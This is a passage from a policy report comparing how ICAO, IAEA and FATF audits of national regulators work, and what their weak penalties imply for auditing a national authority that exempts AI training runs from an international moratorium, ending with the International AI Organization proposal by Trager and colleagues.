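The exemption was in the government's official journal from the first day, so FATF did not have to discover it. It still took 20 months to obtain an agreed international judgment on the exemption. State A's training run would take about two months, so a finding on the same schedule would arrive roughly a year and a half after training ended. By then the laboratory should already have deleted the model. If it had instead used the model to build a successor, the finding would come too late to prevent that.

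### The response from Washington and from critics

The Treasury commented on the evaluation on 6 November, after FATF had adopted the report but before it was published. According to Pycraft, the Treasury headlined its press release as FATF's recognition of how effective the American system is. This was a fair description of nine of the 11 outcomes. The public heard the government's account of the results more than three weeks before it heard the criticism.

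The U.S. Treasury Department had already defended the exemption in stronger terms in August, when it called the final rule "a victory for common sense" in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*.

Critics object mainly that the Treasury has used regulation to undo what Congress enacted. On 27 October 2026, the day before FATF's plenary opened, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon. They argue that FinCEN exceeded its powers by exempting nearly all the entities Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). They want the court to strike down both rules and are also challenging the planned deletion.

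The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also reviews tax transparency, had reached a similar view of the facts. *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the OECD found the United States only partially compliant on the availability of ownership information in June 2026. WealthBriefingAsia quotes the OECD's finding that nobody was enforcing penalties even against the foreign companies that still had to report.

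### What happens to the exemption now

Deleting the exempted companies' reports could make FATF's request harder to meet. FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to do so, and the public comment period closed on 30 November, a day before FATF published its evaluation. The plan for the United States doesn't mention the deletion. If a later government restored the reporting duty after FinCEN had deleted the reports, companies would have to file millions of them again.

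The United States has until late 2029 to complete its plan, by which time the president whose administration granted the exemption will have left office. If it fails to act, the first formal consequence would be a mission to meet ministers, about five years after the exemption.

The court in Oregon could act sooner and, unlike FATF, can annul the rules. In early December 2026, American companies still did not have to report their owners, and the exemption for US persons that FATF had asked the government to remove was still in force.

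## Why do poor audit results so often go unpunished?

The United States received a lower grade and one more recommendation because of its exemption for domestic companies. Mild consequences like these are common because all three schemes rely on someone other than the auditor to impose serious consequences for a bad result.

| | ICAO audit | IAEA review | FATF evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a state refuse? | Not openly, since it has signed an agreement to host audits, but it can ask for a postponement | Yes, because the IAEA needs an invitation, though EU members must issue one every ten years | In theory, but a country that stays out risks a place on the public lists |
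| Does the public see the result? | Scores by area and unresolved SSCs, but not answers to single questions | Yes, unless the host objects | Yes, the whole report |
| How often does review recur? | No fixed interval; about every 16 years at the 2025 rate | Ideally every ten years | About every six years in the current round |
| What follows a bad result? | A corrective action plan and, after an SSC, sometimes flight restrictions | Recommendations and, if the host wishes, a follow-up visit | Enhanced follow-up and, for the worst results, possible grey-listing |
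| Who imposes it? | ICAO requires the plan; other governments restrict flights | Nobody; the host decides what to do | FATF runs the follow-up and the list; banks, investors and governments impose the cost |

ICAO has no power over a country's airports, and FATF has none over its banks. When FATF updated its lists in October 2026, FinCEN alerted American banks. But according to the National Law Review, the banks' obligations come from US law, regulations and sanctions. FinCEN also cautions banks against cutting off customers indiscriminately. The penalty for a bad evaluation therefore depends on what other governments have written into their own laws and how cautious private firms are.

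### How the United States and the EU restrict foreign airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The programme assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats jointly with American carriers. FAA staff visit the national regulator and assess it using a checklist based on ICAO's eight critical elements. They discuss the findings with the government, and then the FAA alone places the country in Category 1 (its regulator meets ICAO's standards) or Category 2 (it does not).

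Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but they can't add any, and those that don't yet fly there can't start. American airlines can't sell seats on the existing flights under their own flight numbers.

The FAA downgraded Mexico, a close partner, to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored Category 1 in September 2023. During those 28 months, American airlines could add flights across the border but Mexican airlines could not. The penalty therefore did relatively little harm to the United States, which made it easier to impose.

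The EU Air Safety List, which dates from 2006, restricts airlines directly. The European Commission decides which airlines to list after consulting a committee of national aviation experts. The evidence includes ICAO's findings, inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports, and replies from the airline and its regulator. The Commission can ban one airline, limit it to particular aircraft, or ban every airline that a country certifies if the regulator can't or won't supervise them properly. A banned airline can't fly to the EU with its own aircraft, but it may hire a plane and crew from an airline that is not on the list.

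The FAA and the Commission both treat ICAO's audits as one source of evidence among several. They don't have to act on a low score, and they can also act without one.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand suffered more from an ICAO finding than most countries have, and its case shows how long each part of the process takes.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO auditors find serious weaknesses in how Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation certifies airlines |
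| March 2015 | Japan and South Korea stop Thai airlines from adding flights, including charters |
| 18 June 2015 | ICAO publishes an SSC |
| 1 October 2015 | A new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, takes over |
| 1 December 2015 | The FAA moves Thailand to Category 2 |
| 6 October 2017 | ICAO lifts the SSC |
| 22 April 2025 | The FAA restores Category 1 |

Japan and South Korea acted almost three months before ICAO's public warning, because ICAO shares serious concerns with other governments before it publishes them. Thai airlines had to cancel or rearrange charter flights just before the April holidays.

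Thailand's old aviation department had regulated airports while also running many of them, so the government gave the airports to a separate body. The new authority then rechecked from scratch every Thai airline that flew abroad, with help from the consulting arm of Britain's aviation regulator. Airlines that had not passed by September 2017 had to stop international flights until they did. The prime minister, who led a military government, used special powers to speed up the changes. Few regulators elsewhere could reorganise themselves so quickly.

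ICAO's concern lasted less than 28 months, whereas the American downgrade lasted more than nine years. One reason may be that the downgrade did Thailand less commercial harm. Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October 2015, so the downgrade blocked no existing flights, while Japan and South Korea were important markets for Thai airlines. But the FAA also makes its own assessment and may have wanted changes that took longer. The case still supports the idea that regulators reform fastest when their airlines are losing business, although the same government might have responded to the embarrassment alone.

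### Canada, 2005 to 2026

Canada, which hosts ICAO's headquarters, fell from 95.3% in its 2005 audit to 65.1% in 2023, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations (ICAO-related Amendments)* (2025). *Flight safety oversight in Canada plummets, draft UN agency report finds*, a Canadian Press story carried by iNFOnews, reported that a confidential draft had put the new score at 64, with large falls in aircraft operations, airports and air navigation.

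The visit took place in May and June 2023, and ICAO published the score that December. Transport Canada's *International Civil Aviation Organization Audit 2023* (2024) says Canada was one of the first countries to have a full audit under a revised method, so part of the fall in its score may reflect a harder test. Canadian and international rules also had time to diverge between audits. The transport minister told parliament, in an answer recorded by openparliament.ca, that global aviation had changed significantly in the 18 years since the previous audit.

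ICAO raised no Significant Safety Concern (SSC) about Canada. Niles's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit* quotes Air Canada as replying that ICAO had not audited the safe operation of Canadian aircraft, and WestJet as replying that the audit concerned Transport Canada, the regulator, not the operators. Both were right, but because the audit did not cover the airlines, the companies with most to lose from a bad score had little reason to press the government about it.

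The Canadian government filed corrective action plans by ICAO's 45-day deadline in January 2024 and set up a branch to deal with ICAO compliance. According to Transport Canada's *Deputy Minister's appearance at the Committee of the Whole* (2025), ICAO had accepted most of the plans by May 2025 and was due to send a validation mission that December.

New regulations followed in November 2025, 29 months after the auditors left. Among other things, they required the government to oversee foreign doctors who examine pilots, and required pilots to read back certain safety information to controllers. Officials put the total cost at about C$290,000 over ten years, of which 231 small businesses would together pay less than C$1,500. Some of the changes only made mandatory what companies were probably doing already, such as having facilities for training air taxi pilots. The changes cost so little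 that the delay evidently reflected a lack of urgency.

Canada was still working to align with ICAO's standards in 2026. Transport Canada's *Canadian National Aviation Safety Plan* (2026), published in June, lists the consistent application of those standards as one of four organisational problems. In July the government made an interim order, a temporary rule that it can issue faster than a regulation. The order (Canada Gazette, 2026) covers matters such as controllers' phrasing, language tests, and what a pilot must do on hearing a distress call. Gilbert (2026), in *Transport Canada Moves To More Fully Align with ICAO*, attributes the order to misalignments that ICAO found in 2023 and 2025, and reports that ICAO was due back in December 2026.

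None of these documents records any restriction by another country. The 2025 regulations warn that other states "could" impose advisories or restrictions, and in August 2026 the Canadian Business Aviation Association was still describing operational restrictions as something to avoid. The main consequences for Canada have been bad publicity and demands on staff time. ATAC, an association of Canadian airlines, worried that Transport Canada would divert effort from services that were already very poor to improving the grade.

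Canada may have been treated fairly, since its airlines had nine accidents and no deaths in 2024, and ICAO had not found the kind of immediate danger it found in Thailand. But foreign governments also had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with a country that has a large aviation market, builds aircraft and shares a long border with the United States. Either explanation could account for the inaction, so we can't tell from two cases how much Canada's size protected it.

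### What does grey-listing cost?

FATF's grey list is the best place to look for a measurable penalty because it is public and has included dozens of countries. In theory, foreign banks respond to a listing with extra checks, which slow payments and raise costs. allAfrica described Côte d'Ivoire's situation this way when the country left the list in October 2026, but added that removal did not guarantee cheaper borrowing.

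The highest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which economic variables to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the list, or about $6 billion a year in an economy of $80 billion. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

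This is a very large effect for a list that doesn't oblige anyone to stop doing business. Countries are usually put on the list when their institutions are weak, and investors may be leaving for the same reasons. Statistical controls can correct for this only if the data capture those reasons. For example, a government that has just lost a war against smugglers might lose both its investors and its standing with FATF, and its trade and inflation figures wouldn't show why.

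Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. They used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions, to compare payments between pairs of countries before and after a listing. The number of payments into a listed country fell by up to 10%, but the number out of it did not change. They found only limited evidence of any effect on trade. Payments data reflect what banks do much more directly than total capital flows, so this estimate deserves more weight as a measure of the list's direct effect. Because it counts payments, it can't rule out a loss of investment made through a few large ones.

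In *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) studied 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general loss of capital from blacklisting. Some of the blacklisted countries were financial centres whose customers valued secrecy, and a warning about weak controls might even attract such customers.

Governments that fear the economic damage of being blacklisted can also change their laws even when the actual damage is small. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing, and attributed this to pressure from financial markets. This is evidence about legislation, the part of the system that a government can change most easily.

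Together, the studies make it likely that grey-listing hurts some countries, but nobody has reliably measured how much. They provide little evidence about rich countries, because Kida and Paetzold left them out and few have ever been on the list.

### Which treaties achieve their aims?

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 strongest. Treaties on trade and finance had consistently succeeded, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had mostly failed to produce their intended effects.

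The study also compared features of treaty design, such as arrangements for transparency and complaints. Of the features negotiators could choose, only enforcement mechanisms appeared able to make the weaker kinds of treaty more effective. An audit on its own is a transparency measure, so this finding counts against relying on audits without penalties.

The study does not show that any treaty will work if it carries trade penalties. The treaties it found successful regulate trade and finance, and their members usually want the result, which is more trade. A state that signs a halt to AI training gives up something it wants, in the hope that its rivals will do the same. States also choose which treaties to join and how strict to make them, so treaties with enforcement may differ from the rest in other ways.

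The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is better evidence for trade measures. Its members agreed to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available, so countries had less and less to gain by staying out.

### Why the consequences are weak

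Governments consented to these audits partly because the terms were mild. If ICAO could suspend a country's international flights, many states would have refused to sign the memorandum that lets ICAO's auditors in. States also keep some control after an audit, because a government that doesn't request a validation mission can leave a poor score in place until ICAO's next visit. Guyana scored 63.4% in a 2024 audit, and its regulator plans to request a mission in 2027, after completing its corrective plan. The head of the regulator, Egbert Field, said that states "hardly" ask for such missions, according to *Guyana records 63.9% ICAO compliance* (Chabrol, 2026).

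Diplomacy affects what a report contains. An IAEA team leader has to consider whether the host government can achieve a recommendation, and a FATF member's report goes through months of negotiation before the plenary adopts it by consensus. ICAO is less exposed to diplomatic pressure because its staff calculate the score from answers to fixed questions, and other governments don't vote on it. That may be why ICAO could take 30 points off its own host country's score. Softened reports therefore partly explain why poor results go unpunished at the IAEA and FATF, but in aviation the weakness is in what happens after the report.

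Governments that judge one another are also reluctant to set a precedent that could be used against them. If they voted to cut flights for every state that scores below 75% in ICAO's audits, roughly 100 of them would lose flights. FATF is more willing to act against its own members, and has grey-listed Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. But it has never grey-listed a member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies.

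Small budgets make detection less likely and results older. FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* gives Fiji's last audit as 2019 and its next as 2028, which is quick by ICAO's standards. If a regulator follows a bad practice for two years and auditors arrive at a random time once in 16 years, roughly ICAO's 2025 pace, the chance that they arrive during those two years is one in eight. If they then recognise the practice half of the time, the chance of exposure is one in sixteen, and the loss from being caught would have to exceed sixteen times the gain to deter a government that weighs only gains and losses. ICAO doesn't choose its visits at random and monitors states in between, so the real chance of exposure is higher, but long gaps between audits still leave plenty of time to misbehave.

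ICAO's audits have no pass mark, and no particular score triggers a penalty. Newspapers gave Canada a C for 64, while Guyana's aviation minister called 63.4 a "comfortable pass". A significant safety concern (SSC) comes closer to a trigger, but foreign governments still decide for themselves how to respond, and states often resolve the concern before those governments have to decide. In April 2026 ICAO's validation team raised Nigeria's score from 70.12% to 91.30%. The same exercise led to an SSC, which Nigeria then closed, according to Nigerian Tribune's *Keyamo lauds NAMA over successful ICAO validation mission*.

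Even a government willing to impose a penalty can do little unless the other state needs access to its market. If Guyana closed its airports to Canadian airlines, Canada would lose a few routes, while Guyana would lose one of its links to North America. If the United States did the same, Canadian airlines would lose their largest foreign market. Small states can usually punish a large one only by acting together, but each would rather the others bore the losses. The AI proposal by Trager and colleagues would address this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certification.

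### What if the state at fault is the largest market?

Penalties that depend on market size have less effect on the countries with the largest markets, and these countries also run the lists of countries to be penalized. The EU keeps its own list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and European banks must apply extra checks to business involving them. This list normally follows FATF's but covers only countries outside the EU. In 2025 the Commission added Monaco and Côte d'Ivoire, both then on FATF's grey list. Bulgaria was also on the grey list at the time, but the EU's list could not include it because it is an EU member.

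The United States would be even harder to punish. If FATF grey-listed it, foreign banks would have to decide how much extra checking to apply to American business. The Bank for International Settlements found in 2025 that the dollar was on one side of 89% of currency trades, so a bank that avoided American counterparties would damage itself far more than the United States. Grey-listing also hurts countries partly because American investigators and courts do much of the enforcement of FATF's standards abroad, so other members would be relying on the United States to help enforce a penalty against itself.

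Other states did act against an American decision in March 2019. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft after leaving part of the certification work to Boeing's employees. China grounded the type on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA was still defending it. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Europe's regulator then reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself instead of relying on the FAA's review, and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

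The Boeing 737 MAX groundings worked because each country could bear the consequences. An airline with a few of the aircraft could use others for a while, and the losses fell mostly on Boeing. Regulators only had to stop accepting one American approval, not close a market to the United States as a whole. They acted without any ICAO audit, in response to two crashes that had killed hundreds of people. The deaths gave them a strong reason to act and made it hard for Washington to retaliate.

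A doubtful exemption for a training run would leave much weaker evidence than poor oversight does in aviation. The laboratory would have the finished model on its own machines, and other governments would have nothing like a foreign aircraft at their own airports that they could ground. If the United States or China granted the exemption, the governments best placed to object would include that country's closest trading partners, which would have to weigh a definite loss of trade against a suspicion they could not prove.

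## How have these audits worked between hostile states?

A government that expects a bad finding can call the auditor biased, and its allies can then ignore the result. Austria and Canada had little reason to try this, because the governments backing the auditors were mostly friendly. A moratorium would require governments to believe findings about their enemies, including favorable ones. ICAO and FATF have both had to judge states during serious conflicts, with mixed results.

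### Russia at ICAO, 2022 to 2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying hundreds of aircraft leased from foreign companies. Western sanctions forced the owners to demand the aircraft back. Most were on the registers of Bermuda and Ireland, and Bermuda began suspending their airworthiness certificates in early March.

Russia kept the aircraft. On 19 March the government adopted Decree 411, which let airlines put leased aircraft on the Russian register without proof that they had been removed from the foreign one. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) quotes the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, telling the upper house of parliament that almost 800 had already moved. He said that if Russia returned them, it "would remain without aviation".

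The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two states at once. The state of registration must make sure that the aircraft is fit to fly, so a second registration puts the validity of its certificates in doubt (ICAO, 2022). Bermuda could no longer inspect the aircraft that Russia had also registered, and other states had no reason to recognise Russia's certificates for them.

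| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March | ICAO's Council, its 36-member governing body, asks staff to clarify the matter with Russia |
| 18 March | ICAO warns all members that Russian airlines may be flying abroad with suspended certificates |
| 28 March | ICAO sends Russia a mandatory information request |
| 26 May | A committee in the audit programme gives Russia until 15 June to resolve the problem |
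| 15 June | ICAO raises a significant safety concern (SSC) and tells all members |
| 22 June | The Council, by majority, calls on Russia to stop and refers the matter to the Assembly of all members |
| Mid-September | The 90-day deadline passes and ICAO's public website shows a red flag against Russia |

Public evidence allowed ICAO to issue an SSC 79 days after its information request without sending anyone to Russia. Russia had published the decree, and Bermuda and Ireland had published lists of the aircraft. Nineteen Council members also submitted examples of flights, including an Aeroflot flight from Colombo to Moscow on 6 June in an Airbus whose certificate Bermuda had suspended three months earlier.

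Russia has mostly attacked the motive for the finding. In *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), a paper for ICAO's Assembly, Russia complained that ICAO had not carried out an on-site audit. It pointed out that it had scored 80.69% in its last full audit, in 2014–2015, and that its airworthiness score of 77.4% was above ICAO's 75% target. It also claimed that its larger aircraft had 1.6 accidents per million departures between 2020 and 2024, against an average of 2.0 across ICAO's members. Russia blamed sanctions for the double registration and asked the Assembly to rescind its 2022 resolution condemning Russia.

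None of this rebuts the finding, because a regulator can score 77.4% on airworthiness and still let airlines fly particular aircraft on invalid certificates. An accident rate for the whole fleet also doesn't show whether particular aircraft had valid certificates.

Russia has a better argument about the Council's handling of the case. The Council's paper covered both the registration of aircraft and the violation of Ukraine's airspace, so a technical finding reached the Assembly alongside a condemnation of the war. The 19 states that brought the complaint were also a majority of the 36-member Council and could have carried the vote alone. But the audit programme's committee had reached its conclusion almost four weeks before that vote, and Russia could have settled the question by proving that the aircraft had been removed from their old registers.

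The EU had banned 21 Russian airlines in April 2022, two months before the SSC. According to FlightGlobal, the transport commissioner, Adina Valean, insisted that the ban was "not another sanction". It had little effect on Russia because the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines.

China's behaviour is better evidence that double registration was a real problem. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* reports that Russia asked Bermuda to remove about 450 aircraft from its register, probably because China had banned aircraft registered twice. Bermuda refused, since only the owner could make such a request. China was not hostile to Russia, and in 2024 it joined Russia and 16 other governments in condemning "unilateral coercive measures" over aircraft registration. It appears to have applied the rule against double registration without waiting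 for ICAO's finding, but it reached the same practical conclusion as Russia's opponents.

According to Russia, the SSC was still in force in September 2025, more than three years after ICAO raised it. Thailand had cleared its SSC in less than 28 months by rebuilding its regulator, but Russia would have had to return or buy the aircraft. Some owners later settled with Russian buyers, which reduced the number of aircraft in dispute. ICAO has not announced lifting the SSC. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the EU still banned 22 airlines certified in Russia.

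ICAO's 2025 Assembly did not give Russia the sanctions relief it wanted, according to ch-aviation. Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Russian airlines still depended on indirect imports of parts for more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing models. Russia also failed to regain the Council seat it had lost in 2022. It received 87 votes, six short of the 93 it needed, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. The UK government (2025) called this a clear message to states that violate international law. But about 45% of ICAO's members were willing to seat a state with a significant safety concern (SSC) against it.

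Russia did not stand for election again at an extraordinary session of the Assembly in November 2026. UNN's *Ukraine and its partners applied pressure* attributes this to joint pressure from Ukraine, the United States and Europe, but its source is a Ukrainian ministry.

### Russia at FATF

FATF blacklisted Russia in 2000, took it off the list two years later and made it a member in 2003. FATF's most recent full evaluation of Russia, published in December 2019, was fairly favourable. The assessors found that Russia understood its money laundering risks in depth and had laws to deal with them. They wanted better supervision of banks and more prosecutions in complex cases, especially where criminals moved money abroad.

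In June 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FATF barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards, evaluations and membership. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion began.

FATF suspended Russia because of the war in Ukraine. Its statement called Russia's actions contrary to the organisation's core principles and a gross violation of its members' commitment to cooperation and mutual respect. The statement did not cite the 2019 evaluation or any failure to meet particular Recommendations. Russia still has to apply FATF's standards and pay its dues, and remains an active member of the Eurasian Group, one of FATF's regional bodies. FATF continued the suspension in October 2026, according to The Tribune.

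Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia as well, but FATF has not. One reason is that FATF decides by consensus, and several members have kept close relations with Moscow. A listing is also supposed to follow from weaknesses in a country's controls, and it would have been awkward to argue that Russia's were weak so soon after a good report. FATF therefore punished Russia by restricting its membership and left its ratings alone. This protected the ratings, but it also meant that a state with respectable audit results lost its vote for reasons unrelated to the audit.

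### Pakistan's grey-listing, 2018 to 2022

India has long accused Pakistan of sheltering armed groups that attack India. In February 2018 the United States, with support from Britain and other European members, asked FATF to put Pakistan under review for weak controls on terrorist financing. Press accounts of the confidential meeting reported that China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected at first, but that China and Saudi Arabia then dropped their objections. FATF grey-listed Pakistan that June.

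Other governments nominated Pakistan for FATF's list before its full evaluation, which the regional body for Asia and the Pacific published in October 2019. The evaluation rated Pakistan partially compliant or non-compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations and low on 10 of the 11 outcomes. FATF's threshold for referral was then 20 weak ratings on the Recommendations, so Pakistan would have qualified on its results alone. FATF acted when it did because of the nomination, but it is hard to argue that hostility from other governments was the only reason Pakistan was on the list.

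India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, nevertheless claimed credit in July 2021, telling members of his party that "due to us" Pakistan was under FATF's scrutiny and on the grey list. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that he had confirmed what it had always said about India's role, and questioned whether India could fairly co-chair the regional group that assessed Pakistan's progress. The objection was reasonable, since a domestic judge who boasted of having secured a conviction would have to step down. But FATF's system relies on governments that have interests in one another's results.

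Later critics of the list could quote Jaishankar's remark, though it probably overstated India's power. India could not have listed Pakistan without the agreement of FATF's other members, including China, Pakistan's closest partner.

Pakistan complied with FATF's demands despite its complaints. Its first action plan had 27 items. In February 2020, days before a FATF plenary, Pakistani courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, of financing terrorism. By June 2021, Pakistan had completed every item except one, which concerned prosecuting senior leaders of terrorist groups listed by the United Nations. FATF then added a second plan with seven items. A team visited Pakistan in the late summer of 2022, and FATF removed the country from the list on 21 October.

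India had relied on FATF's judgments against Pakistan, but it did not treat Pakistan's removal from FATF's list as proof that the country had changed. Its foreign ministry acknowledged that FATF's scrutiny had forced Pakistan to act against well-known terrorists, but said the action had to be credible, verifiable and irreversible. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India pressed for Pakistan's return to the list. FATF condemned the attack that June but did not relist Pakistan.

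### Did Japan lobby for Myanmar?

Governments can also use their influence to get a country off a list. FATF blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022 after it missed a deadline for fixing its controls. The army had seized power the year before, and the civil war that followed helped drug production and scam centres grow.

On 30 October 2026, the last day of FATF's plenary, Reuters reported in *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026) that Japan wanted FATF to stop requiring extra checks on transactions with Myanmar, citing a senior Japanese official and another person familiar with the matter. The official said that Japanese companies had stayed in Myanmar after the coup, and that Japan believed removing Myanmar from the blacklist would make business easier and help the economy recover. The second source said at least one other major Asian country supported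 the idea.

FATF's own most recent assessment suggested the opposite. In June it had found some progress, but said Myanmar urgently needed to investigate and prosecute money laundering, among other things. The October plenary kept Myanmar on the blacklist and repeated its call for action against the scam centres.

Japan's finance ministry then denied the report and said that it wanted Myanmar to make the necessary improvements. Lianhe Zaobao's *日本财政部否认推动将缅甸移出反洗钱黑名单* adds that Reuters reached one of its two sources again on 5 November, and that this person stood by the account. A spokesperson for Myanmar's government, which had the most to gain from leaving the blacklist, had told Reuters that several "friendly countries" supported its effort to do so, and that the United States, China, Japan, India, South Korea and Indonesia all recognised its progress.

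If Japan did lobby, it failed, at least in October. Failure was likely because FATF decides by consensus, so removing Myanmar requires the agreement of members that have no companies there. FATF's discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Japan ever made the case formally or whether other members rejected it on its merits.

### China's evaluation in 2019

China's evaluation came during a trade war with the United States. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) led the assessment team, which visited in July 2018. FATF adopted the report in February 2019 and published it that April.

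The assessors praised China's investigations and its seizure of criminal assets but gave it low ratings on four of the 11 outcomes, which covered company ownership, the precautions that banks and other businesses take against laundering, financial sanctions against terrorists, and financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Four more outcomes received moderate ratings. Nine low or moderate ratings would have led to a referral to the grey-list process. China had eight, so FATF put it in enhanced follow-up instead.

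China's central bank presented the report as recognition of the country's progress, but acknowledged problems and promised to work on them. China has since created a register of company owners and passed a revised law against money laundering, which took effect in January 2025. Both addressed weaknesses that the assessors had found, though the government also had its own reasons for wanting them, including the fight against corruption.

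The US government appears to have accepted FATF's report on China too. Marshall Billingslea, a US Treasury official, was FATF's president when the plenary adopted it, and his vice-president, Xiangmin Liu of China's central bank, succeeded him that July. American officials have since accused Chinese networks of laundering drug money, but their complaint is about how China uses its powers, not about FATF's assessment.

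Beijing might have used the audit body's American president as an excuse to reject the findings, but it had several reasons not to. An IMF team had led the work, a Chinese official was about to take over the presidency, and the formal consequences were mild. China's reaction to nine weak outcomes would have been a harder test.

### Do political ties predict who is listed?

FATF's formal criteria clearly do much to determine which countries it reviews. From 2010 it referred countries for review if they had weak ratings on at least 10 of the 16 Recommendations it then considered most important. Morse, whose research on blacklists and terrorist financing laws relies on this process, argues that technical scores largely determined which countries FATF considered. Pakistan and China both ended up where their ratings would have put them, which is consistent with her argument.

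Few studies test the opposite explanation directly. A good test would check whether, among all countries that met the referral threshold, those closer to FATF's powerful members (measured, for instance, by UN votes) were less likely to be listed. It would look separately at nominations, extended deadlines and removals, where members have the most discretion. It would also need to control for wealth, because rich countries tend to have both better laws and better relations with other rich countries.

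Even listings that follow the scores perfectly could be biased if some countries are scored too generously. In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as clients and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. Firms in tax havens were much more likely to ask for proof of identity than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The havens had spent years under pressure from FATF and other bodies, while the United States was in no danger of being listed. The experiment is evidence that outside pressure had fallen unevenly, although it tested only one kind of control.

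Technical criteria therefore seem to be a better predictor than friendship of which weak states FATF lists, but they explain less about why the strongest states stay off the list.

### Accepting bad news and doubting good news

Governments accepted criticism most readily when they could bear the consequences of acting on it. China could build an ownership register, and Pakistan could prosecute men it had long tolerated, though this hurt its government politically at home. Russia could satisfy ICAO only by giving up much of its airline fleet or paying for it during a war. It had strong reasons to call the finding political, and its opponents made this easier by condemning the invasion in the same document.

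A state's claim that a finding is political is a poor guide to whether it will comply. Pakistan called its listing by the Financial Action Task Force political for four years, yet completed 34 action items. Third countries' responses are often a better guide to whether a finding is sound than the state's own objections, especially when those countries have no wish to punish the state. China, for example, turned away Russia's doubly registered aircraft.

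Rivals were much slower to accept favourable findings. Pakistan's removal from the grey list did not reassure India, and Russia's favourable evaluation in 2019 did not soften Ukraine's campaign to blacklist Russia. Both governments had their own evidence of the danger they faced, and a review of laws and prosecutions didn't address that danger. An exemption authority's clean audit would have to overcome the same doubt. Only in China's case do two rivals both seem to have accepted the report, which was critical and carried no serious penalty.

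## What would an audit of an AI exemption authority examine?

The fullest published proposal for auditing national AI regulators comes from Trager and colleagues, who in 2023 called for an International AI Organization (IAIO). Under their approach, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would certify a state's regulatory system and leave the state to regulate individual firms and projects. Trager and colleagues had ordinary licensing in mind, but much of their design also applies to an exemption authority, which is a licensing agency that normally refuses applications.

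### The International AI Organization

The IAIO would agree minimum standards with national regulators, then certify the states that had put them into law and could enforce them. Its assessors would probably also judge results, as FATF's do. In one version of the standards, each state would have to license:

- models above a set amount of training computation, for example 10^24 FLOP;
- the firms that train them;
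- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips.

Before a training run, a firm would describe its data, training method and hardware to its national regulator. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the run took place on that hardware.

Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included any AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips. The chip ban looks easier to apply, because software crosses borders without customs checks and inspecting a product such as a gearbox doesn't reveal which AI system helped to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to cope with software. They also admit that the system could unravel if a few large markets left, because other states might then stop enforcing the bans too.

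National regulators, not IAIO staff, would deal with the firms, mainly to protect trade secrets. Trager and colleagues describe the national agencies as a "firewall" between the laboratories and international officials. National agencies could also respond faster to violations. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, though the state would still impose any penalties.

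Some secrets would reach the IAIO anyway. For example, its staff might need to know how efficient the best algorithms have become to set a sensible limit on computation. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which began to use national intelligence reports after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA restricts such material to a few staff, who sign nondisclosure agreements, and governments can brief its director general in private. A state could also recommend a safety standard without explaining the technical reason for it. Trager and colleagues still expect leading states to withhold some information.

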